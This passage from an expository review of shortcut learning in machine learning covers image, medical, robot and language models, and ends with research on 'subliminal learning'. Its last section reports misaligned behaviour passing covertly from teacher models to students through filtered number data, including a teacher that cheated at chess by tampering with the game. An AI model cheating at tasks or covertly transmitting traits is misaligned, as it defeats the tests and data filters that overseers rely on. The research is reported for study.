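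Nakkiran (2019) gave the most direct counterexample in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) recognizes both adversarial examples that use real cues and ones that are bugs, and describes the bugs as blind spots of one set of weights.

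Ordinary image datasets contain fragile cues that predict the label, and standard training uses them. That claim has held up well, although the broader claim that adversarial examples are never bugs is false. People may recognize some of these cues too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and were right well above chance for most of the images. It also notes that networks became less accurate on natural images when researchers removed the fragile features, so a designer may have to give up some accuracy to make a model robust.

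### How an easy cue can crowd out a perfect one

In these cases the unwanted cue adds information, but Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that in many tasks it adds none. Someone who can see the hair in a photograph doesn't need to know the person's gender to tell whether they are blond. A model that used only the hair would have the lowest possible loss on the training source and would also work elsewhere. Yet networks trained on celebrity photographs use gender as a shortcut for hair colour.

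*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows how this can happen in a small network. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases, called the minority group. All the other numbers are noise.

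The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative (ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's output is the average of these products. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts all the weights a little after each batch of examples. Every batch is new, so the network cannot succeed by memorising examples.

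All the weights start small. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. The two then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows by a roughly constant proportion at each step. The weights for XOR grow at a similar proportional rate, but they begin this growth smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Most examples push the shortcut weight in the same direction from the first step, whereas their pushes on the weight for either of the first two numbers mostly cancel out. A neuron learns about XOR only from inputs where those two numbers decide whether its sum is above zero. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction almost always equals the third number.

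Growth of the XOR weights nearly stops at this point, although most of the training is still to come. With the logistic loss used here, an example influences the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ is its margin, the network's output multiplied by the label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right. Majority examples have large positive margins by now, so they have little influence. The network gets the minority examples badly wrong, so each has a lot of influence, but there are very few of them. The shortcut weight has also become so large that it, rather than the first two numbers, almost always determines whether each neuron is active.

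The theorem describes the network after it has trained on roughly as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. With high probability, its accuracy is then at least $1-d^{-C}$ on the majority group and at most $d^{-C}$ on the minority group, for a constant $C$. As $d$ grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0. The hospital rule produced the same pattern, but it was the best rule available, whereas a perfect rule was available to this network.

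The proof holds under fairly restrictive conditions. It covers two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights and very large batches. It also requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The proof describes the network at one point in training, so it leaves open whether the network would learn XOR later.

For weaker correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that it would. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, the shortcut weight overshot and then shrank, and around step 500 several neurons picked up XOR. The network ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two cues and eventually classified both groups of examples correctly, although it never lost the shortcut. They also analyse an idealised single neuron, in which the XOR weight catches up with the shortcut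 weight after a time of

$$\tau^* = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*}, \qquad \gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where $s_0$ is the XOR weight when the shortcut weight levels off. The quantity $\gamma^*$ is the log-odds the shortcut contributes, which is 2.20 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, as for the hospital. Starting from an XOR weight of 0.01, cutting the minority from 10% of the examples to 1% makes the wait nearly five times as long, and cutting it to 0.1% makes it about 32 times as long. If real networks behave at all like this, a few more minority examples could matter more than many extra majority ones.

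Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw the same order of learning on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut for their class. Their network learned colour quickly and the digits only later. Adding random noise to the images increased its reliance on colour, and using smaller batches reduced it. Their theory likewise predicts that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts while small batches favour the intended cue, but it assumes that the network has already split into one part for the shortcut and one for the intended cue. This is compatible with the XOR theorem, which requires batches large enough to leave little randomness.

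### Availability and predictivity

XOR is hard to learn because it requires combining two inputs, but a cue can be easy or hard to learn for other reasons. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built datasets with two cues and varied both properties independently. They made a cue more available by multiplying it by a larger number, and could make it less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which the model would have to undo.

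They also needed a measure of overuse, since relying on a shortcut is sometimes correct. They define shortcut bias as

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

where reliance is how closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the intended cue. By this measure the hospital rule has no bias at all, because the optimal classifier makes the same decisions.

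Hermann and colleagues trained networks on data with two cues. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If that cue was available enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times larger than the other cue, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Nonlinear networks were also more biased than linear ones.

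Hermann and colleagues support this with a theorem about very wide two-layer networks. Let $a_i$ be the scale of cue $i$ and $\mu_i$ the separation between the two classes along it, which grows with its predictivity. A linear network is equally sensitive to both cues whatever their scales. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, so it favors a cue that is right 85% of the time over one that is right 90% of the time once the first cue's scale is more than about 1.24 times the second's. They call the bias inevitable in nonlinear networks, which seems too strong. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, and only after several approximations, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

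The experiments on images are more persuasive. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied on the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. The network also overused backgrounds in Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds against land or water scenes. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, yet as the backgrounds became more predictive, accuracy on birds in mismatched scenes fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved that accuracy. Hospital scans have a similar imbalance. In Zech's study, most regions of an NIH scan were enough to identify the hospital, while pneumonia may cloud only one part of a lung.

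Availability is still a loose concept. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists competing definitions of a simple feature, including low frequency, a short description, and how well a linear rule can recover it from an untrained network. The paper itself measures simplicity by the number of bits a rule must combine, which would be two for XOR and one for the shortcut. Availability is also hard to separate from predictivity in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the label. When a Waterbirds dataset contained two shortcuts, the measure failed to detect the one that the network learned more slowly. Explaining a model's use of a feature by its availability can be circular unless someone measures availability before training.

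### Why a perfect fit can still use the shortcut

Puli and colleagues object to simplicity-based accounts because an early preference for easy cues doesn't explain why training fails to switch to a perfect cue later. They offer a different explanation that applies even to linear models. Their inputs have 300 entries. One is the label itself, one is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with the usual log-loss, then tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, accuracy was 100% in training but below 40% in the test. The training loss was about $10^{-9}$, so training had not got stuck.

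When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always reduces the log-loss further. The weights therefore keep growing during training, while their direction converges to that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 1 on the perfect cue achieves this margin with a squared weight of 1. Because the shortcut is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect with a squared weight of only 0.01.

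The shortcut gets some training examples wrong, but the model can use noise to correct them. When there are many noise entries, each exception has a distinctive noise pattern, and small weights spread across that pattern can correct it without disturbing the other examples much. With 100 examples, ten of them exceptions, and 1,000 noise entries, a solution that combines the shortcut with noise has a sum of squared weights of roughly 0.1, a tenth of the sum for the perfect cue. Puli and colleagues prove that for a strong enough shortcut, a large enough scale and few enough exceptions, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples.

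This does not contradict the finding that linear networks are unbiased. In the setting Hermann and colleagues analysed, neither cue was perfect and there were no noise entries that the network could use to memorise the exceptions. The problem here arises because the network has both an easy cue and room to memorise the cases where that cue fails.

If this explanation is right, penalising very large margins should help, because a model that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the examples where the shortcut predicts the label correctly. On Waterbirds, four losses that do this raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, averaged over only two runs each. But the argument assumes that some available cue predicts the label perfectly. In the two-hospital example, the lungs predict the label correctly only 85% of the time, and the optimal predictor should be more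 confident about some scans than others.

### Equal scores, different models

In the examples so far, training consistently led models to rely on a particular cue. D'Amour and colleagues describe cases where the cue can vary from one training run to another. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training source. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the team gets.

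Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ that a patient stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 per day. A disease with $\beta = 0.25$ and $D = 20$ fits, and at its peak about 48% of the population would be infected at once. A disease with $\beta = 2.2$ and $D = 0.5$ fits equally well, and would peak at about 0.4%. Gradient descent may return either of these pairs or another that fits, depending on where the search starts.

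The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no use for predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

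One hundred copies of a language model were trained to judge how similar two sentences are. Every copy's scores correlated closely with human judgements (0.87 to 0.90), but the copies differed in how much they associated professions with gender. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In another test, ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set.

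These differences are hard to explain if the training data force a model to use a shortcut, since every copy should then have the same fault. But underspecification doesn't fully explain the pixelation results either. All 50 networks lost over half of their accuracy, and the differences between them were much smaller than that loss. Changing the seed explores only some of the models that fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, so much more robust models may exist that no seed would find. Retraining a few times and keeping the best copy would have recovered a few points of accuracy at most.

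### What data from one source cannot determine

Suppose two teams receive the same 10,000 scans and diagnoses. One wants to diagnose patients at new hospitals, and the other wants to forecast how many beds hospitals A and B will need for pneumonia patients next month. The hospital where a scan was taken is a good cue for the forecast. If both teams run the same training procedure with the same seed, they will get the same model, because the procedure has no information about how each team plans to use the model and so can't tailor it to that use.

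Training may happen to favour the right cue, the lungs, in which case the first team would be lucky. But the preference comes from the training procedure, and the team can't tell whether it matches what they wanted by collecting more data from the same source or getting a better held-out score. To find out, they need information from outside that source.

One option is to intervene. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, apply a result from the theory of causation to language models that learn from rewards for correct answers. If a hidden factor causes both $X$ and $Y$, the two will be correlated even when $X$ has no effect on $Y$. A reward that depends only on their observed values does not distinguish this case from one in which $X$ causes $Y$, but setting $X$ independently of its usual causes does. For the X-rays, a team could scan a random sample of B's patients on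 A's machine. About 10% of them would still have pneumonia, so the mark would no longer be informative. The team would learn only which link is causal, and someone would still have to decide whether the task requires a causal link, which the bed planners' task does not.

Data from several sources can also help if the team records the source of each scan, but the team must choose what should stay the same across sources. Cloudy lungs add 1.73 to the log-odds of pneumonia at both hospitals, but the probability of pneumonia given cloudy lungs is 98% at A and 39% at B because the base rates differ. An algorithm that requires this probability to stay the same would reject the lungs along with the scanner mark. A cue that is equally reliable at both hospitals, such as a portable scanner, could pass either test and still be unwanted.

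Labels for a suspected cue, such as a record of which hospital each scan came from, are also outside information, but they don't help with cues that nobody has thought of.

Domain knowledge can rule out some solutions before training starts. Epidemiologists facing the two-parameter problem use measurements of how the virus develops in patients to narrow down $D$, and surveys of how often people meet to narrow down $\beta$. Radiologists know that pneumonia affects the lungs, so a team could mask everything else in the image. The scanner's mark on the lung region would remain, however.

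## What studies of different model types have found

Zech and colleagues used labelled scans to train a convolutional network, which detects local patterns by sliding the same small filters across the whole image. Their result leaves open whether the hospital shortcut was a fault of this design or of training with labels. Other researchers have since found that models with different designs, models trained without labels, robots and language models also learn unintended patterns. A model's design still affects which cues it uses and how heavily it relies on them.

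### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, published an experiment with a task that looks impossible. They took a collection of over 25,000 knee X-rays and trained a small convolutional network to predict whether each patient avoided beer, or avoided refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUC as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Guessing would give 0.5. (ZME Science reports these figures as accuracy rates, which are a different measure.)

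The X-rays contain many cues that a model could use. Networks trained on the same collection identified the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. They could also identify the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the scan. The networks may recognize the clinic from where technicians place labels, or from the blacked-out areas that hide patient details.

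Hill and colleagues note that a network's ability to learn these properties doesn't prove that it uses them to predict beer drinking. For a single yes-or-no cue, AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in how common the cue is in the two groups. To reach the network's AUC of 0.73 by itself, such a cue would have to be 46 percentage points more common among abstainers than among drinkers. It seems more likely that the network combined several weaker cues, which would also explain why the researchers had little success in removing them. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill says that a network that cannot use one cue will learn another it had previously ignored.

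Drinking beer leaves no known mark on a knee, but a knee X-ray still contains some evidence of whether the patient drinks it, because men and women have different knees and, on average, different drinking habits. The network's predictions can therefore rest on real correlations, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that beer affects knees.

### Cues that belong to the disease

A misleading cue can be part of the illness itself, unlike cues from clinics and machines, which are unrelated to it. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick studied models that predict a tumour's genetic properties from microscope images, a method that would be quicker and cheaper than genetic testing. Their data came from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*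 (2026).

One target was mutation of the gene BRAF. In colorectal cancer, these mutations often occur alongside microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a model can predict them fairly well by recognising MSI. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI, and 80 of those have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the other 850. A model that detected MSI perfectly but could not detect BRAF mutations themselves would have an AUC of about 0.79 for BRAF. Its AUC would be 0.5 among the patients with MSI and 0.5 among those without it.

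The Warwick team ran this kind of check on real models and found that performance fell substantially within subgroups such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers, according to University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. A model that responded only to BRAF's own effects on the tissue should do about as well within the subgroups as overall, although scores from small subgroups are noisy. The researchers explain in The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* that the distinction matters to patients because BRAF mutations and MSI call for different treatments.

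They also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already assign to rate how abnormal the tissue looks. On some tasks the models scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored about 75%. The model fails on patients who have a BRAF mutation without MSI, or MSI without the mutation. Testing at another hospital might not reveal this problem, since the two may occur together there too.

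*RoentMod* used an image generator to add a single disease to chest X-rays that had no abnormal findings. Existing chest X-ray models then gave higher probabilities for other diseases as well as the added one.

### Foundation models that encode the hospital

Many pathology teams now start from a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a huge collection of images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the team trains a small classifier on those numbers. Jonah Kömen, Edwin de Jong, Julius Hense and colleagues tested 20 such models in a study published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Their benchmark, PathoROB, contains around 100,000 tissue patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, reports that the hospital a patch came from could be identified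 from its representation with 88–98% accuracy.

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and all 20 models picked up these differences to some degree. In one tumour dataset, Phikon-v2 grouped image patches mainly by hospital, while Virchow2 grouped them mainly by whether they were cancerous and secondarily by hospital.

A representation can encode which hospital an image came from without a classifier using that information, so the classifier's errors are better evidence of whether it does. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced mistakes about cancer type to images of other classes from the same hospital. Kömen and colleagues also describe a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

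### Training without labels

Foundation models often learn without human labels, so labels can't be the only source of the problem. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined several ways of training without them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.)

The researchers first built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with captions. The scans came from an NIH collection with no COVID-19 cases and a GitHub collection of cases with and without COVID-19. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% on the whole test set but 75.2% on the GitHub scans. The test set had only 25 COVID-negative GitHub scans, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of them, or about ten. It made no such errors on the NIH scans. The researchers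 also analyzed which parts of the images made PubMedCLIP treat two COVID-19 scans as similar, and the analysis pointed to text printed on both.

Kauffmann and colleagues then compared four general image models with the same architecture. CLIP learns to match images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture. The fourth learned from labels in the usual way. The researchers tested the models on types of truck, before and after adding a logo to every image. They also tested them on species of fish, first with all the test photographs and then with only those that included people.

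| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The pattern makes sense given what each model had to learn. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and text in a picture helps with that, so CLIP is sensitive to logos. For a model that learned to match two crops of the same photograph, if a person is holding a fish in the middle of the photograph, both crops will probably include the person, which is enough to match them without using the fish.

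Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the learning method than from the data. The table only partly supports this. CLIP learned from image-caption pairs collected from the internet, so both its data and its objective differed. On fish, it lost only slightly more accuracy than the model trained with labels.

The researchers' clearest evidence comes from a method that isn't a neural network. It detects defects in manufactured goods by measuring how far each new image is, pixel by pixel, from images of good products. When the researchers switched to a better way of resizing images, which smooths out fine detail, the share of defects the method missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had been relying partly on fine-grained noise.

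How heavily the method relied on noise depended on one exponent in the distance formula. Suppose a defect changes 10 pixels by 1 unit each, while noise changes 1,000 pixels by 0.01 each. If the method adds up the plain differences, both contribute 10. If it squares them first, the defect still contributes 10 but the noise contributes only 0.1. With the same data for each exponent, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.93 to 0.74 with plain differences, from 0.92 to 0.80 with squares, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers.

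### Comparing architectures

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared convolutional networks with multi-layer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn which patches to combine. They planted artificial cues in the training images, using position and brightness to indicate the class, and then tested the models with and without those cues.

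The transformers relied on the planted cues most and the convolutional networks least. Transformers that weren't given the position of each patch almost entirely ignored the real content of the images. A longer version, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025), reports the same ranking on four datasets of small images. It also reports that models relied on the cues more at higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each training step.

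This ranking may not hold for large models trained on realistic data. Transformers also differ from one another. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) compares a standard vision transformer with one that processes only selected patches. Both were trained on photographs tinted a different colour for each class. The selective model did better on untinted photographs, especially when it could process more patches.

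If one layer were responsible for shortcuts, engineers could replace or retrain it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for such a layer in three convolutional networks and a transformer. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on images with a shortcut and the rest on images without it. The shortcuts were a digit in the corner of the image, the background behind a bird, and the link between gender and hair colour.

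No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy on clean images. Early blocks contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later blocks by losing the cues that work when the shortcut is absent. Where the shortcut was encoded depended heavily on the dataset and architecture, which together explained 87.0% of the variation in fine-tuned models. A repair that targets particular layers may therefore work on one network and fail on another.

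### Robots and language models

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot episodes. In a simulator, all three consistently picked up a Coke can when instructed to put a spoon on a towel. The spoon task and the Coke task came from different parts of the collection, and the policies seem to have selected the task based on how the scene looked.

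The researchers reproduced the problem with a real robot. They fine-tuned a policy on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first instruction.

Their explanation is that laboratories collect robot data separately, each with its own few scenes and tasks. Let $u$ be something that should matter, such as the instruction, and $v$ something that shouldn't, such as the viewpoint. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets have no instructions or viewpoints in common, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. Then either one reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, so they share exactly one bit of information. As a proportion of their average entropy, this is

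$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $I$ is the shared information, $H$ is entropy (a measure of variety in bits), and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two sub-datasets. With one instruction and one viewpoint in each, $C$ is 0 and the ratio is 1. With four equally common instructions and four viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the ratio falls to a third. But the shared information is still one bit, because the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset. Variety within each sub-dataset dilutes the shortcut without removing it.

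Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the ratio that falls as the sub-datasets overlap and reaches zero when they share all their values. This seems too optimistic as stated, because proportions also matter. Suppose hospitals A and B both have the same two types of scanner, but A uses the first for 90% of its patients and B for only 10%, regardless of who is ill. Every combination of scanner and diagnosis then occurs at both hospitals, yet 82% of the patients scanned on the first type have pneumonia.

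Language models can use sentence structure in much the same way. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models learn to associate grammatical patterns with subject areas, and that this association can override a question's meaning. A model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because the words follow the same grammatical pattern as a question about where Paris is. They found the effect in open models and in OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but today's strongest models may behave differently.

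### Whether larger models outgrow the problem

The best evidence that larger models trained on more diverse data might be more robust comes from pathology. In the PathoROB study, such models were among the most robust, as were models that combine images with text. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the benchmark's robustness index measures how far biology, rather than the source hospital, determines which images a model treats as similar. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that robustness had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data.

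These differences seem to hold across more than one test. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranks 20 models by a different measure and finds similar rankings on three benchmarks. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, several foundation models performed fairly well with new stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

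However, models with more training data were often also trained on data from more hospitals, so a correlation across 20 models can't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that diversity matters more than volume, although it measured overall performance rather than reliance on shortcuts. The robot policies were trained on over a million episodes and still confused the scene with the task.

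Targeted training can also make a model much more robust without making it larger. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), extra training against the effects of stains and scanners raised the robustness index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366. The scores converged at around 0.9, and the least robust models gained almost as much as the gap between the best and worst of the original 20 models.

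Scale is most likely to help when a model neglects a good cue because the cue is hard to extract. A larger model with more varied training may learn to recognise cloudy lungs more reliably, and would then rely less on the scanner mark. But if the lungs remain weaker evidence than the hospital, as in the two-hospital example, a better predictor will still follow the hospital whenever the two conflict. Adding more hospitals changes that only if the hospital becomes a weak predictor of illness.

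## How training data can teach more than its visible content

Someone who suspected the scanner mark, the logo or the camera angle could look for it in the inputs. A trace in the data can be harder to find, because it may be spread over thousands of examples, none of which looks unusual. The crowdworkers in Geva's study left such traces in their questions. Language models leave them too, and developers now train many models on text that other models wrote.

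### Why a model copies the habits of its source

Suppose someone writes random-looking numbers, but 12% of them end in 7 instead of the expected 10%. A list of 50 would contain about six numbers ending in 7 instead of five, which a reader wouldn't notice. A list of 100,000 would contain about 2,000 more than expected, which is 21 times the standard error.

Training responds to such habits even when no reader would. Language models usually learn by minimising log-loss, and its expected value splits into two parts:

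$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the source's outputs and $q$ is the model's. The first term is the randomness of the source, which no model can reduce. The second measures how far the model is from the source, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only by copying every pattern in the source's outputs, including those unrelated to the topic. Learning about the sevens lowers the loss by only about 0.003 bits per number, but over 100,000 numbers that adds up to about 300 bits.

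A model trained on another model's number sequences starts to write similar sequences, as expected. Much more surprisingly, the training can also change the model's answers to questions about animals.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect. The researchers make a teacher from a language model, for example by instructing it to love owls. The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the required format. The student is a fresh copy of the original model and never receives the instruction about owls. The researchers fine-tune it on the remaining lists.

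The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase. The trait also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning on maths problems. A misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, produced misaligned students even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

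The filter might have missed some hint about owls. Cloud and colleagues looked for one by reading examples themselves and by asking language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably found the trait. Better evidence against a hidden hint comes from changing the student model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained a hint that other models could understand, it should have affected Qwen2.5 too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but they probably started from the same partly trained model.

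Some hidden transfer works differently. In an effect called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and a preference such as a liking for the United Kingdom can pass to students built on other models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up studies found subtle signs of the preference in those answers, and that people and language models could often spot them by reading. The filter probably missed these signs.

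A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits. They trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase, collected its answers to unrelated instructions and removed anything about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers the teacher generated, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none that contained a man's name. A third teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for students of teachers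 without the trait.

These transfers depended on the setup. When the teacher learned to imitate an arbitrary mathematical function, its student learned part of the function only if it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). A student trained on the tokens the teacher chose learned to answer in the right format, but its answers were no better than always guessing the average.

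### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why the student and teacher must match. If both models start from the same weights, a single small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights by $(1, 2)$, in some small unit. Suppose also that the output on a number prompt rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output is then higher than the student's by $3 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 1$. Training the student to match it raises the student's output by moving its weights in the direction $(3, -1)$. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the overall movement is still towards the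 teacher, because the dot product $3 \times 1 + (-1) \times 2 = 1$ is positive. If the rates were $1$ and $-1$ instead, the teacher's output would be lower by 1, and the student would move in the direction $(-1, 1)$, which also has a positive dot product with $(1, 2)$. The gap in outputs and the direction of the student's step depend on the same rates, so any minus sign appears twice and cancels.

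The general argument is the same. Let $d$ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let $J$ hold the rates at which the outputs on a training input change with each weight. The gap between the teacher's outputs and the student's is about $Jd$. A gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on the squared gap moves the student's weights by $\varepsilon J^\top J d$. Its component in the teacher's direction is therefore proportional to

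$$d^\top (\varepsilon J^\top J d) = \varepsilon \|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

If $d$ came from a gradient step on some loss, such as the loss for naming owls, to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss. The product is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on these inputs unchanged. When the two models start from different weights, the teacher's gap depends on one set of rates and the student's step on another, so the product can have either sign.

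The theorem has a narrower scope than the experiments. It covers a single small step and gives the direction of movement but not its size. It also describes a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had its original weights plus an instruction. According to *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), Blank and colleagues proposed a way to close this gap. In their proposal, the instruction acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and fine-tuning builds this vector into the student.

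### A small classifier that learns digits from noise

A smaller experiment shows the effect without any language. A teacher network and a student network start from the same weights. Each has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits with the ten outputs, and its training ignores the extra ones. The student then learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. After this training, the student can classify handwritten digits, even though its training data contained no digit images or labels.

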